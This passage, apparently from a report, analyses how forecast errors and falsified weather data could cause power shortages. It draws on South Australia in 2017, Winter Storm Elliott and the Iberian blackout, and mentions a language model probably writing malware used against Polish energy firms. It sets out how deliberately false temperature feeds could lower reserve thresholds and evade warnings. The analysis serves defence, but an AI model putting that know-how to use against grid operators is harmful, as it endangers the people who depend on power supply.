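Official evidence from 2026 that AI helped intruders attack energy systems is limited. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written much of the file-destroying program used against the manufacturing company. One part of the program contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and used a method that seemed intended to save time but made the program slower. CERT Polska did not draw the same conclusion about the other program, which the attackers used at the renewable sites and the large heat and power plant.

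Setola goes much further, saying that an AI system chose the targets in Poland and tried different attacks on each, and that a blackout occurred. CERT Polska's account supports neither claim. It describes the activity at some substations as at least partly automated, which an ordinary script could explain, and reports no blackout. But Setola's more general point, that AI can shorten the time intruders need to learn how unfamiliar industrial equipment works, is plausible.

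### Why an attacker might choose one route or the other

An attack on equipment can succeed without anyone believing a false forecast. The attacker can choose when to strike and usually finds out quickly whether the attack worked. The attacker can also take advantage of real cold weather, as the timing in Poland may suggest. A false forecast causes a shortage only when supply is already tight and operators notice the error too late, and the attacker controls neither condition.

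Preparation can take a long time, however. Investigators found signs of intruders at the large Polish plant from March 2025, nine months before the attempt to destroy its files, although they could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. Attacks on equipment also leave obvious damage, which prompts investigations and can lead to public accusations against a government. That may not deter a state that wants to intimidate another country. *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (Boero, 2026) reports that French prosecutors suspect a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in an October 2026 attack that also targeted equipment directly, driving supermarket refrigerators to 50°C at night.

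False weather data would suit someone who wanted the damage to look like an ordinary mistake. It might also suit an electricity trader, because a false wind forecast could move prices without causing a shortage. The trader would have good reason to keep the error small enough for the grid to absorb. The known cases fit a profit motive fairly well, since people falsified weather readings for money while suspected state groups damaged equipment. But there are few cases, and none of the falsified readings targeted an electricity market.

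No publicly known attack has combined false weather data with an attack on grid equipment, and no known power shortage has resulted from falsified weather data. A combination could be worse than either attack alone. Operators normally compare wind forecasts with live output, but in Poland they lost contact with some of the sites that report it. If the forecast had also been false, they would have had less information to correct it. They would still have seen a shortfall from meters elsewhere and the grid's frequency.

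The lack of known cases is better evidence against crude tampering than against subtle tampering. Destroyed control equipment is obvious within hours, but a forecast that someone has made two degrees too warm looks like an ordinary bad forecast. Even at Charles de Gaulle, where the reading jumped by 4°C while every neighbouring station stayed the same, nobody filed a complaint until after a second incident. Smaller changes spread over many stations might never have attracted attention. Attackers who wanted to cause a shortage would find it harder to stay hidden, because the error would have to be large enough to exhaust the reserve, and operators would probably investigate an error of that size.

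## South Australia, February 2017: a wrong forecast and the reserve rule that followed

Unintentional forecast errors have contributed to power shortages, though no known shortage has resulted from falsified weather data. One of the best-documented cases occurred in South Australia on 8 February 2017, during a heatwave. Demand exceeded the forecast, the wind dropped faster than expected and several power plants were out of service. Shortly after 6 p.m. the grid operator ordered a cut of 100 MW, but customers lost about 300 MW of supply.

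Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the data, but the operator would have faced much the same situation if someone had. The event therefore shows how quickly a forecast error can use up a grid's spare capacity, and how few options operators have once they notice.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid and the wholesale market in eastern and southern Australia. Its *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017) gives a timeline of the day in market time, which in summer is half an hour behind Adelaide time. *Electricity spot prices above $5000/MWh* (2017), by the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), compares the forecasts with what happened, also in market time.

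### Demand, wind and temperature

Adelaide reached 42°C, about one degree more than the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service, had forecast over the previous 48 hours. AEMO used temperature forecasts from private companies, which were too low for most of the time after midday. The demand forecasts were also too low.

| Half-hour ending (market time) | Actual demand (MW) | Forecast 1 hour earlier | Forecast 4 hours earlier | Forecast 12 hours earlier |
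|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:30 p.m. | 2,677 | 2,527 | 2,415 | 2,283 |
| 4:00 p.m. | 2,802 | 2,714 | 2,503 | 2,383 |
| 4:30 p.m. | 2,910 | 2,796 | 2,616 | 2,472 |
| 5:00 p.m. | 2,979 | 2,864 | 2,706 | 2,545 |
| 5:30 p.m. | 3,007 | 2,913 | 2,732 | 2,625 |
| 6:00 p.m. | 3,046 | 2,951 | 2,733 | 2,660 |
| 7:30 p.m. | 3,009 | 2,910 | 2,791 | 2,588 |

The forecast for 6 p.m., made four hours earlier, was about 10% too low. Chen and colleagues produced average errors as large as this with false temperatures in their Swiss simulations, though the South Australian error lasted only an afternoon and evening.

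The weather forecast probably explains only part of the error. Even half an hour ahead, when the temperature was hardly in doubt, the demand forecasts for 4 to 6 p.m. were 52 to 107 MW too low. This suggests that AEMO's demand model underestimated how much power people use in extreme heat. The model was based on few recent examples, as demand had last exceeded this level in January 2014, according to WattClarity's *Initial Analysis* (2017), by the energy consultant Allan O'Neil.

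Wind output matched the forecast until 4 p.m., when the wind speed began to fall sharply. At 2 p.m. AEMO had forecast about 175 MW of wind power for the half-hour ending at 6:30 p.m., and at 4 p.m. it raised that forecast to about 200 MW, which made it less accurate. By 6 p.m. the wind farms were producing only about 100 MW, out of an installed capacity of 1,595 MW, and their output was still falling.

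AER's figures also show how several moderate problems added up. Demand at 6 p.m. was 312 MW higher than AEMO had forecast four hours earlier. The wind farms that AEMO schedules produced up to 111 MW less than forecast, and plant faults and heat removed another 115 MW. The limit on imports through Murraylink, one of the two power links with Victoria, was 39 MW lower than forecast. These differences total as much as 577 MW, almost three quarters of it from the errors in demand and wind. For comparison, AEMO had expected at 8 a.m. to have 536 MW to spare at the tightest point of the day.

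The low demand forecasts also produced low price forecasts. Four hours ahead, AEMO forecast a 6 p.m. price of $579 per megawatt-hour, but the actual price was $13,160. Plant owners who relied on the forecast had little reason to get more capacity ready.

### Private forecasts from public thermometers

As RenewEconomy's *Regulator blames AEMO errors for South Australia blackout* (2017) reported, AEMO relied on private weather forecasters. It averaged hourly forecasts from two companies, Weatherzone and Telvent. The article also reported that AEMO had not updated its forecasts during the day, but by AEMO's account, it received new temperature forecasts every hour and used them to revise its demand forecasts.

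RenewEconomy also wrote that the Bureau of Meteorology had correctly forecast 42°C, but the AER puts the Bureau's forecast about a degree lower. Switching to the public forecast would probably not have removed the error.

The AER criticised the private forecasts for not adjusting adequately to temperatures already recorded, and AEMO for apparently not monitoring the forecasts' accuracy. Comparing each new forecast with the latest readings would have revealed the problem during the afternoon. The same comparison could expose a falsified weather feed, as long as the readings were genuine.

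The two private forecasts were not fully independent, because both companies used readings from the Bureau's stations in Adelaide and at Adelaide Airport. AEMO's demand model used actual temperatures from the same two stations, so a false reading at either one could have affected both forecasts and the model.

With only two stations, each strongly affects the average. Between 2 and 3 p.m. a sea breeze cooled the airport from 40.7°C to 35.8°C. If the city's temperature stayed the same, the average fell by almost 2.5°C, although the airport soon warmed back above 40°C. AEMO does not say whether this affected its demand forecast. A tampered thermometer like the one suspected at Charles de Gaulle would make up half of such an average, compared with one thirtieth of Météo-France's national index.

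### A gas turbine four hours away

Pelican Point is a gas-fired power plant near Adelaide with two gas turbines of 160 MW each and a steam turbine that runs on their waste heat. Its majority owner, the French company Engie, withdrew half of the plant from regular service in 2015. On 8 February one gas turbine was idle. Together with the unused half of the steam turbine, it could have added about 235 MW, more than twice the cut that AEMO later ordered.

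How quickly an idle turbine can start depends on how its owner has stored it. A turbine in dry storage needs about four days to return to operation, while one in wet storage needs about four hours or less, according to the judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Pelican Point Power Ltd* (Besanko, 2023), the case that AER later brought against the plant's operating company. The plant's idle turbine had been in wet storage or in use since November 2016. It also needed fuel, and the company argued that its contracts for gas and pipeline transport covered only half the plant.

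The power system's problems began at 5:25 p.m. The turbine needed four hours' notice, so AEMO would have had to order it to start by about 1:25 p.m. to have it running in time. AEMO first warned of low reserve that afternoon at 3:18 p.m., almost two hours too late.

AEMO asked Engie about the turbine at 5:39 p.m. Engie replied that it had no gas for the turbine, which would need at least four hours even with gas. At 6:01 Engie said that if AEMO ordered the turbine to start, it could connect to the grid by 7 p.m. and reach full output by 7:45, which was still too late.

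AEMO also had outdated information about the plant. In *Australian Energy Regulator v Pelican Point Power Ltd (No 3)* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia found that the capacity available for 8 February had risen from 224 MW to 320 MW by 3 February, but that the company had not promptly told AEMO. The court ordered the company to pay a $900,000 penalty. The unreported 96 MW nearly equalled the 100 MW cut. However, the figure covered capacity that the plant could provide with 24 hours' notice, so AEMO would still have had to foresee the need for it.

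### From a 100 MW order to a 300 MW cut

By late afternoon, South Australia's available plants were running at or near full output, and imports from Victoria had to cover the rest of demand. The larger link, Heywood, was carrying about its maximum of 600 MW. Murraylink can carry about 220 MW, but AEMO had limited it to 78 MW because, at a higher flow, the failure of a particular line in New South Wales could have caused a voltage collapse in western Victoria.

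At 5:25 p.m. the flow through Murraylink was more than 100 MW above this limit. All customers still had power, but the grid might not have withstood losing that line. Under the market's rules, AEMO had 30 minutes to make the system secure again. It looked for more supply, found none that could arrive in time, and ordered load shedding at 6:03.

The order went to ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, which told the local network company, SA Power Networks, to cut off 100 MW. The cuts began at 6:10 and reached about 300 MW by 6:20. SA Power Networks later acknowledged an error in its load-shedding software. AEMO allowed 100 MW to return at 6:30 and the rest at 6:40, and all customers had power again by 7:08.

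The software error, not the shortage, therefore caused about two thirds of the cut. Tens of thousands of people lost power, but the load shedding worked as AEMO intended. The flow through Murraylink fell back within its limit at 6:15, and no wider blackout followed.

### Whether a better forecast would have prevented the cut

AER concluded that more accurate forecasts would probably have revealed the shortage earlier and given AEMO more options. One option, according to a separate summary (AER, 2017), was ordering Engie to make more of Pelican Point available.

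O'Neil was less sure at first. The morning after the cuts, he wrote that a better same-day forecast might not have changed the outcome, because every available plant was already running. He revised this view later that day, when the idle turbine at Pelican Point started up.

On 9 February, Adelaide reached 41°C, but this time AEMO's forecasts four and 12 hours ahead were about 150 MW too high. They showed a coming shortage, so AEMO asked plant owners for more supply. None responded, and AEMO then ordered Engie to start the second turbine. Pelican Point's output rose to around 320 MW, and nobody lost power.

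The two events show why the direction of a forecast error matters. An overestimate of 150 MW led to an intervention that raised prices in two states, while an underestimate of 312 MW contributed to a power cut. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time of the intervention, AEMO and Engie had learned from the previous evening. AEMO knew that the turbine could start within hours, and Engie had more time to find gas.

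### A warning threshold that includes forecast errors

Before 2018, AEMO assessed reserve by whether the grid could withstand equipment failures. It declared a level 1 lack of reserve when two successive failures could cause a shortage in a state. It declared level 2 when the state's forecast spare capacity was smaller than the most it could lose in a single failure, usually the output of its largest generating unit. Level 3 meant that load shedding was imminent or under way.

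This test did not account for errors in the forecast itself, an omission that had become more serious in South Australia. After the coal-fired Northern power station closed, the largest possible failure was smaller, which lowered the threshold, while the risk of forecast errors had grown. On 8 February AEMO issued its level 2 warning at 5:13 p.m., only 50 minutes before it ordered load shedding.

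Queensland had a similar scare four days later, but no load shedding followed. Demand rose almost 300 MW above the forecast and available plant capacity fell by just over 700 MW. Together these changes came to about 1,000 MW, more than the largest single failure of about 700 MW.

AEMO proposed a new test in August 2017. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, approved it that December in its *National Electricity Amendment (Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions) Rule 2017* (2017). The new process began on 15 February 2018, according to AEMO's *Issues Paper Changes to RLD Guidelines* (2018).

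The rule determines the level of forecast spare capacity below which AEMO warns the market. It does not make AEMO buy a fixed amount of reserve. After a warning, plant owners can offer more power and large customers can use less. If that isn't enough, AEMO can order plants to run, or it can use emergency reserve it has under contract.

AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) set out the method. AEMO first forecasts the spare capacity in each mainland state for every half-hour:

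spare capacity = available plants + available imports + wind and large-scale solar output − demand

Afterwards it compares the forecast with what happened:

error = forecast spare capacity − actual spare capacity

A positive error means the state had less spare capacity than AEMO expected. Because the formula covers plants and imports as well as demand and renewables, the error includes the effects of generator breakdowns and lower import limits, not just bad weather forecasts.

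AEMO then uses a statistical model to estimate how large the error might be under the conditions it expects. The model uses the forecast's lead time, the forecast temperature and sunshine, the expected output of wind and solar farms, the current mix of coal, gas and hydroelectric power, and the date and time. For forecasts less than 24 hours ahead, it also uses the current error in the demand forecast.

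The model uses a technique called quantile regression. Ordinary regression would estimate the average error, which is of little help in preparing for a bad day. AEMO wants a value that the error will stay below 95% of the time. In the standard form of the technique, the computer adjusts the model to minimize a lopsided penalty:

penalty = 0.95 × (error − estimate) if the error is larger than the estimate

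penalty = 0.05 × (estimate − error) if the error is smaller

The penalty for an estimate that is 100 MW too low is 19 times the penalty for one that is 100 MW too high. The total penalty is lowest when about one forecast error in 20 exceeds the estimate. AEMO calls the resulting estimate the forecast uncertainty measure and applies it to the next 72 hours. Beyond that, AEMO considers only equipment failures.

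For a level 2 warning, the threshold is whichever is larger:

threshold = max(largest single failure, forecast uncertainty measure)

For level 1, the rule uses the combined effect of the two largest failures instead of the single failure. AEMO also caps the uncertainty measure in case faulty software produces an absurd value. In South Australia the cap rises from 311 MW half an hour ahead to 493 MW at four hours and 701 MW at 24 hours.

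AEMO introduced the present model in June 2024 to replace a Bayesian belief network. It retrains the model every three months, usually on five years of data. AEMO has since proposed a further revision, and its *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026) includes a draft of the new guidelines, published in April.

More cautious thresholds produce more warnings, some of them unnecessary. The Justice and Equity Centre argues in its *Submission in response to the AEMO’s ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026) that unnecessary declarations impose substantial costs on consumers, and it asks AEMO to review its forecasting models regularly.

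### An example with 20 afternoons

A simplified version of the method needs only a list of past errors. Suppose an operator has looked at 20 hot afternoons and found these errors, in megawatts, in its four-hour forecasts of spare capacity:

−180, −150, −120, −100, −80, −60, −50, −30, −20, 0, 10, 30, 50, 60, 90, 110, 140, 180, 230, 310

Nineteen of the 20 errors, or 95%, are no larger than 230 MW, so the uncertainty measure is 230 MW. If the largest generating unit produces 200 MW, the threshold is also 230 MW. A forecast of 210 MW to spare would have passed the old test but now triggers a warning.

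The method still accepts some risk. If the operator forecasts 240 MW to spare, it issues no warning. An error of 310 MW, like the last one on the list, would then leave it 70 MW short. A 99% level would warn of more such shortages but also cause more false alarms.

The rule might not have prevented the cuts of 8 February 2017 either. At 8 a.m. AEMO expected 536 MW to spare at 6:30 p.m., ten and a half hours later. The uncertainty measure is now capped at 575 MW for a forecast that far ahead, so AEMO would have issued a warning then only if the measure had been close to its cap. A warning would have become more likely as the expected spare capacity shrank, but it had to come by early afternoon for Pelican Point to start in time.

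### Why the rule is weaker against a deliberate error

Suppose someone falsifies the temperature feed on a day when the operator in the example will have no spare capacity. The false forecast shows 400 MW of spare capacity, well above the 230 MW threshold, so the operator issues no warning.

None of the 20 past errors was that large, and collecting more wouldn't solve the problem, because accidental errors don't show what someone might do on purpose. The 95% level is also an average over ordinary days, and an attacker could wait for a day with little spare capacity.

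Honest forecast errors partly cancel out, as in the example, where nine of the 20 are negative. False data could push the forecast the same way in every hour, but a run of errors in one direction doesn't prove tampering. On 8 February 2017, an honest mistake left the four-hour forecast below actual demand from midday until 10 p.m., even during the power cuts.

False temperatures could also reduce the uncertainty measure, because the forecast temperature is one of the model's inputs. If the feed showed 35°C on a day that would reach 42°C, the model would estimate the forecast error for a much milder day. Forecasts tend to be less reliable in extreme heat, so the estimate would probably be too small. The false data would then lower both the demand forecast and the margin meant to protect against errors in it.

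Two parts of AEMO's method limit this problem. False temperatures cannot push the threshold below the size of the largest single failure, because that size doesn't depend on the weather feed. The model also uses the current error in the demand forecast, which AEMO can calculate from actual demand. When demand runs far above the forecast, the uncertainty measure for the following hours should rise.

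The threshold can rise only slowly, however. To guard against faulty software, AEMO limits how much the measure for a given half-hour can change from one calculation to the next. In South Australia, it can increase by at most 6 MW per calculation for any half-hour up to 18 hours away. Ten successive calculations could therefore raise the threshold by at most 60 MW, little compared with the 312 MW demand error of 2017. In a fast-moving shortage, correcting the demand forecast directly would help more.

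An operator worried about tampering could plan for a chosen worst case instead of relying only on past errors. It might check, for example, whether it could still meet demand if the temperature forecast were three degrees too low in every hour. Operators already plan this way for the loss of their largest plant. But keeping more plants ready on every hot day is expensive, which is one reason to develop forecasting models that tolerate corrupted data.

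### Measures that buy time

A second weather vendor, like a second weather model, helps most if the operator compares the two forecasts before averaging them. Vendors that use the same thermometers can still make the same mistake, as in Adelaide.

On 8 February, AEMO's intraday revisions reduced the error in the forecast for 6 p.m. from 312 MW four hours ahead to 95 MW one hour ahead. By then it was too late to start the turbine at Pelican Point.

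Fast-starting plants make late corrections to a forecast more useful, but only if some are still idle when operators discover the error. One small gas turbine, Quarantine 4, received a signal to connect to the grid at 5:55 p.m. and was generating by 6:10. It produced only 20 MW, and almost all the other available plants in the state were already at or near full output.

Batteries respond even faster. A large battery could have covered the cut that AEMO ordered, which was 100 MW for 27 minutes, or about 45 megawatt-hours. South Australia opened a 100 MW battery at Hornsdale later that year. PV Tech's *AEMO charts Australia’s rooftop solar boom to 42.5GW by 2036* reports that AEMO expects home and business batteries to grow from 2.2 GW in 2026 to 9.8 GW by 2036.

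However, a battery must already be charged when a shortage comes, and its owner also relies on forecasts. At 3:30 p.m. on 8 February the price briefly reached $2,620 per megawatt-hour, while the forecast price for 6 p.m. was still below $600. An owner who trusted that forecast would have sold the stored energy at 3:30 and had none left for the evening. Operators can avoid this by paying some owners to keep energy in reserve.

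Demand response can also mean paying customers to use less power during a shortage, as in AEMO's *South Australian Electricity Report 2017* (2017). Large factories are especially useful because each can free a lot of power. On 10 February 2017 AEMO ordered a cut to one production line at the Tomago aluminium smelter in New South Wales, which freed 290 MW for an hour. That cut was compulsory load shedding, but a factory could agree to a similar one by contract. Some factories need several hours' notice to stop safely, so they too depend on an early warning.

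Imports can make up for a forecast error in one region if its neighbours have power to spare and the lines can carry it. On 8 February, the capacity of the lines limited imports. A new link adds capacity, but it doesn't help if the neighbours have the same extreme weather and have underestimated their own demand, as happened across much of the eastern United States during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

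## Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022: forecast errors across the eastern United States

Winter Storm Elliott led to the largest controlled power cuts in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that links the eastern two thirds of the United States and much of Canada. On 23 and 24 December 2022, six operators in the Southeast and Kentucky together cut more than 5,400 MW of demand, and hundreds of thousands of customers lost power in freezing weather. Most operators had underestimated demand, but power plants also failed in record numbers. Two other large operators cut nobody off, so comparing them with the six helps separate the effects of the forecasts from those of the plant failures.

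The fullest account is FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator and the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids. On 14 December, the National Weather Service warned of a high risk of temperatures far below normal across most of the country east of the Rockies. The speed of the temperature drop was more unusual than the cold itself. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell from 45°F (7°C) to 3°F (−16°C) in six hours.

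### Eight operators in the same cold

The inquiry focused on eight neighbouring operators. PJM, by far the largest, serves 65 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states between the mid-Atlantic coast and Illinois. Southern Company operates in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplies most of Tennessee and parts of the surrounding states. LG&E/KU is a pair of Kentucky companies that run their grid jointly. The other four are in the Carolinas, and Duke Energy owns two of them.

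| Operator | New plant failures | Power from outside | Most load shed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Nearly 33,000 MW in 24 hours | Up to 1,500 MW of shared reserve from the Northeast | None | – |
| Southern | About 1,400 MW | 1,000 MW from Florida | None | – |
| TVA | Over 6,000 MW | Emergency power from four neighbours, later reduced | Over 3,000 MW | Nearly 8 hours |
| LG&E/KU | About 1,400 MW | 400 MW from PJM, then 400 MW from TVA, both withdrawn | Over 300 MW | About 4 hours |
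| Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress | About 2,000 MW together | Purchases reduced | 1,000 MW and 961 MW | About 3 hours |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | Over 1,000 MW | 100 MW from Southern | About 95 MW | 9 minutes |
| Santee Cooper (South Carolina) | Over 800 MW | Neighbours had none to spare | 86 MW | 17 minutes |

TVA cut customers off on both mornings but not on the evening in between, when its demand reached a winter record of 33,425 MW. That evening it received emergency power from Duke and Southern. By the next morning its neighbours needed their power themselves, more TVA plants had failed, and TVA ordered cuts equal to 10% of its peak demand. The worst shortage did not occur when demand was highest, which suggests that the loss of supply mattered more than high demand.

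Operators that protected their own customers sometimes left their neighbours short of power. On the afternoon of 23 December, PJM withdrew the 400 MW it was sending to LG&E/KU. TVA replaced it but soon needed the power back, and LG&E/KU began cutting customers off just before 6 p.m. The next morning PJM also reduced its deliveries to Duke Energy Carolinas.

PJM narrowly avoided load shedding. Utility Dive reported that its demand response programmes provided only 1,100 MW of a promised 4,336 MW on 23 December, and 2,400 MW of 7,400 MW the next day. PJM still had one measure left that was milder than load shedding, a voltage reduction worth about 1,700 MW.

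The table shows five of the operators' plans for the winter, which give some idea of who was most at risk. A severe winter here means one whose peak demand operators expect to be exceeded about one year in ten.

| Operator | Forecast peak, normal winter | Forecast peak, severe winter | Spare capacity at the severe peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 41,300 MW | 45,462 MW | 8,297 MW |
| PJM | 136,867 MW | 143,782 MW | 9,318 MW |
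| LG&E/KU | 6,453 MW | 7,051 MW | 379 MW |
| TVA | 30,295 MW | 34,363 MW | −1,284 MW |
| Santee Cooper | 5,481 MW | 6,000 MW | About −750 MW |

Southern and PJM, the two operators that shed no load, had planned the largest margins, at 18% and 6% of their severe peaks. LG&E/KU's margin was 5%, but PJM's plan was more cautious than the one-point difference suggests because it already allowed for a major gas supply failure and no wind or solar power. TVA and Santee Cooper would have needed voluntary demand reductions or imports to get through a severe winter peak. Relying on imports is risky in a storm 2,000 miles wide because neighboring systems can run short at the same time.

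### How far off the forecasts were

FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) presents the inquiry's preliminary findings. The eight operators' combined day-ahead forecasts of peak demand were 17,773 MW (6.8%) too low for 23 December and 10,033 MW (3.9%) too low for 24 December. Forecasts made two days ahead had larger errors, of 8.8% and 5.1%. Many operators aim to be within 2 or 3%. The largest day-ahead underestimates by a single operator were 11.6% for 23 December and 5.0% for 24 December.

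*Winter Storm Elliott*, by the consulting firm ScottMadden, reports that PJM's demand forecast was 8,000 MW too low. The error was probably larger. PJM had forecast about 127,000 MW for 23 December and later said this was around 8% below the actual peak, according to PA Environment Daily (2023), which implies a peak of about 138,000 MW and an error of about 11,000 MW. An early estimate in Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* put demand even higher, at 10% above the forecast.

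The figures for PJM's second day are harder to reconcile. According to a presentation by the economist Paul Sotkiewicz, a forecast from 5:45 a.m. on 23 December put demand at 8 a.m. the next day at 119,745 MW, which was 8.62% too low. That would mean the forecast underestimated demand in PJM alone by about 11,300 MW, more than the inquiry's total for all eight operators. The inquiry probably used a forecast from later on 23 December, when PJM had seen how strongly demand was responding to the cold.

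ScottMadden also reports an underestimate of around 10% at Duke Energy Carolinas, but the inquiry found no day-ahead error above 5.0% for the peak on 24 December, when the utility's demand was highest. The 10% could refer to an earlier forecast or a different hour.

### Separating the weather from the model

A demand forecast can be wrong because the temperature forecast was wrong or because the model misjudged how people would respond to the temperature. Forecasters can separate the two with a backcast, which means running the model again with the temperatures that actually occurred. If D is actual demand and f is the model, then

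D − f(forecast temperature) = [D − f(actual temperature)] + [f(actual temperature) − f(forecast temperature)]

The first bracket is the error from the model, and the second is the error from the weather forecast. Suppose an operator forecast 30,000 MW, customers used 32,000 MW and the backcast was 30,800 MW. The model then accounts for 1,200 MW of the error and the temperature forecast for 800 MW.

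Operators that reran their demand forecasts after Elliott with the correct temperatures found that the forecasts were still wrong. The inquiry therefore calls temperature an important factor but only one of several. This evidence shows that the models were partly at fault, but the inquiry does not give an overall breakdown of the error in megawatts by cause, so it is unclear whether the models caused most of it.

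Most of the operators' models used only three years of past data, which contained few holiday weekends and hardly any that were also extremely cold. One operator had temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and its data included no demand at such temperatures. The models generally assumed that a holiday would reduce demand because offices and factories closed, but heating kept it high. TVA's winter planning model also assumed that the most extreme cold would come in January.

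Electric heating made demand harder to forecast in the extreme cold. A heat pump draws warmth from the outside air, but in severe cold it also needs simple electric heaters, which use far more power. A home with a heat pump can use up to four times as much electricity per hour at −10°F (−23°C) as at 32°F (0°C), and a model trained mainly on milder days may miss this steep rise. During the storm, strong winds also drove cold air into buildings, and the temperature fell so quickly that many heating systems ran without a break, so demand dropped less than usual overnight.

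Human judgement helped somewhat. LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper added an allowance for possible error to their forecasts and had the lowest average errors for 24 December. Operators that understood their forecasts also did somewhat better than those that used an outside company's forecast without knowing how it worked.

### Whether forecast errors alone would have caused power cuts

The inquiry concluded that accurate forecasts alone could not have made up for the plant failures. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generating capacity was unavailable because of failures during the storm. Mechanical and electrical faults caused 41% of the failures, freezing 31% and fuel problems 24%. More than three quarters of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the plants' documented limits, so a better temperature forecast would not have prevented most of them. Wind and solar forecasts mattered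 little, because these sources made up about 3% of the eight operators' capacity.

The forecast error and plant failures together nearly caused a shortage at PJM on 23 December. PJM expected to have 158,000 MW available to meet a forecast demand of 127,000 MW, which left 31,000 MW to spare. The forecast error used up about 11,000 MW of this margin, and plants with some 20,000 MW of capacity failed between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., leaving almost nothing. PJM would have had about 20,000 MW to spare with only the forecast error, and about 11,000 MW with only the plant failures. This calculation leaves out exports and reserve requirements, but it agrees with PJM's account of how close it came to load shedding that evening.

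TVA would probably have coped with the record demand if its plants had run as planned. Its winter plan counted on 33,079 MW of supply after allowing for 2,800 MW of unexpected failures. Demand reached 33,425 MW, only 346 MW more than that supply, and TVA expected to be able to reduce demand by 1,626 MW without cutting anyone off. But more than twice as much capacity failed as the plan had allowed for.

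Duke Energy Carolinas is the hardest case to judge. Its record winter peak is 21,620 MW, so a 10% underestimate would be roughly 2,000 MW, which is about equal to the capacity lost to plant failures on both Duke systems and also to the total load they shed. A 5% underestimate would be half that. Even a 10% underestimate is unlikely to explain the load shedding by itself. With an accurate forecast, Duke would still have had its failed plants, though it might have replaced some of the power PJM withdrew.

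Santee Cooper shed load despite having one of the most accurate forecasts for 24 December, while PJM had a large forecast error and shed none. However, Santee Cooper's cut was small and lasted only minutes, so its better forecast may have helped limit the damage.

Forecast errors and plant failures were also partly connected. Many gas plants had not arranged to buy fuel for the hours when operators turned out to need them, and by the time operators called on them, there was no gas left to buy. A higher demand forecast would have given operators a reason to schedule more of these plants before the holiday weekend made gas harder to trade. But gas production also fell sharply because wells and equipment froze, so buying earlier would have helped only some plants.

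Starting plants early might also have exposed faults while there was still time to respond. At PJM, 70.5% of generating units that had been idle for at least four weeks failed during the storm, compared with 45.5% of those that had run more recently. Some of the difference may reflect the age or condition of plants that rarely run.

### Comparison with simulated attacks

The worst day-ahead error during Elliott, 11.6%, was in the same range as the average errors of 9% to 13% in the Swiss simulations. The combined error was smaller, at 6.8%, but it amounted to 17,773 MW, more than twice the 7,200 MW error that a forecast three degrees too warm could cause in France.

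The Swiss figures are averages over many ordinary hours, while those for Elliott cover only the highest demand on two exceptional days. Between 1 and 23 December, PJM's error in forecasting the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day. If the error had been 8% on that day and 2% on the other 22, the average would have been only 2.3%. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global in April 2023 that what matters is the size of the large misses.

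The unintentional forecast errors during Elliott were also almost as one-sided as those an attack would cause, and they covered a far larger area than the errors in South Australia. The inquiry examined 64 forecasts of peak demand that the eight operators made for the two days, one to four days ahead, and only eight were too high.

An attacker would have struggled to conceal Elliott entirely, because the public weather service had been warning about the cold for more than a week. A forecast a few degrees too warm would have been easier to hide, and would have added to the error of models that already underestimated demand in such cold. It could also have discouraged gas plants from buying fuel.

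### What operators have changed since

FERC and NERC recommended that operators study what drives demand in extreme cold, investigate why they had underestimated it, and share methods that work. They said that using AI to analyse detailed data from customers' electricity meters was a promising way to understand demand. They also asked operators to consider scheduling plants several days before severe cold, and paying them for fuel and start-up even if the grid doesn't need their power. Both recommendations had a target date of the end of 2023 and were voluntary, but plant owners faced new mandatory standards for protection against freezing, which began to take effect in October 2024.

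Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already used such a method during Elliott. Its staff sort past errors in demand forecasts, wind forecasts and expected plant failures by the weather at the time. From these errors, they estimate how much capacity could be missing in each hour of the next seven days, in a typical case and in much rarer ones. Australia's measure of forecast uncertainty serves a similar purpose but covers only three days.

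On 21 December, Southwest Power Pool used these estimates to schedule extra plants for the next two days, and it kept scheduling plants early through Christmas. It ordered several gigawatts in advance, mainly from gas plants, partly to give them time to secure fuel. Demand reached a winter record of 47,157 MW on 22 December, but the only load shedding was a two-hour cut of 29 MW in Missouri to correct a local voltage problem. Southwest Power Pool still ran low on reserves twice the next day, and it needed much more gas capacity than the quick-starting plants it had scheduled early provided.

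PJM and its members adopted 30 recommendations of their own and completed some before the next winter, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024). Grid operators then got through severe cold in January 2024 and January 2025 without ordering load shedding for lack of supply, even though PJM's demand set a winter record of almost 144,000 MW in January 2025. FERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) found progress but urged the electricity and gas industries to keep carrying out the post-Elliott recommendations. The absence of load shedding is only weak evidence that demand forecasts improved, because more reliable plants could have produced the same result. Both cold spells also came in January, when forecasting models have more examples of severe cold to learn from than at Christmas.

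## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: how a grid collapses and restarts

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, a mild, sunny Monday, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. In South Australia and during Winter Storm Elliott, by contrast, operators cut off some customers and kept the rest of the grid running.

The Iberian blackout was Europe's first from excessive voltage. The voltage rose too high, power plants disconnected, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Spain had enough power and had been exporting about 5 GW on the morning of the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the work of 49 experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators, found a combination of causes.

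### Frequency and voltage

In a shortage, how fast the grid's frequency falls depends on how much energy the spinning generators hold:

fall in frequency per second = 50 × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

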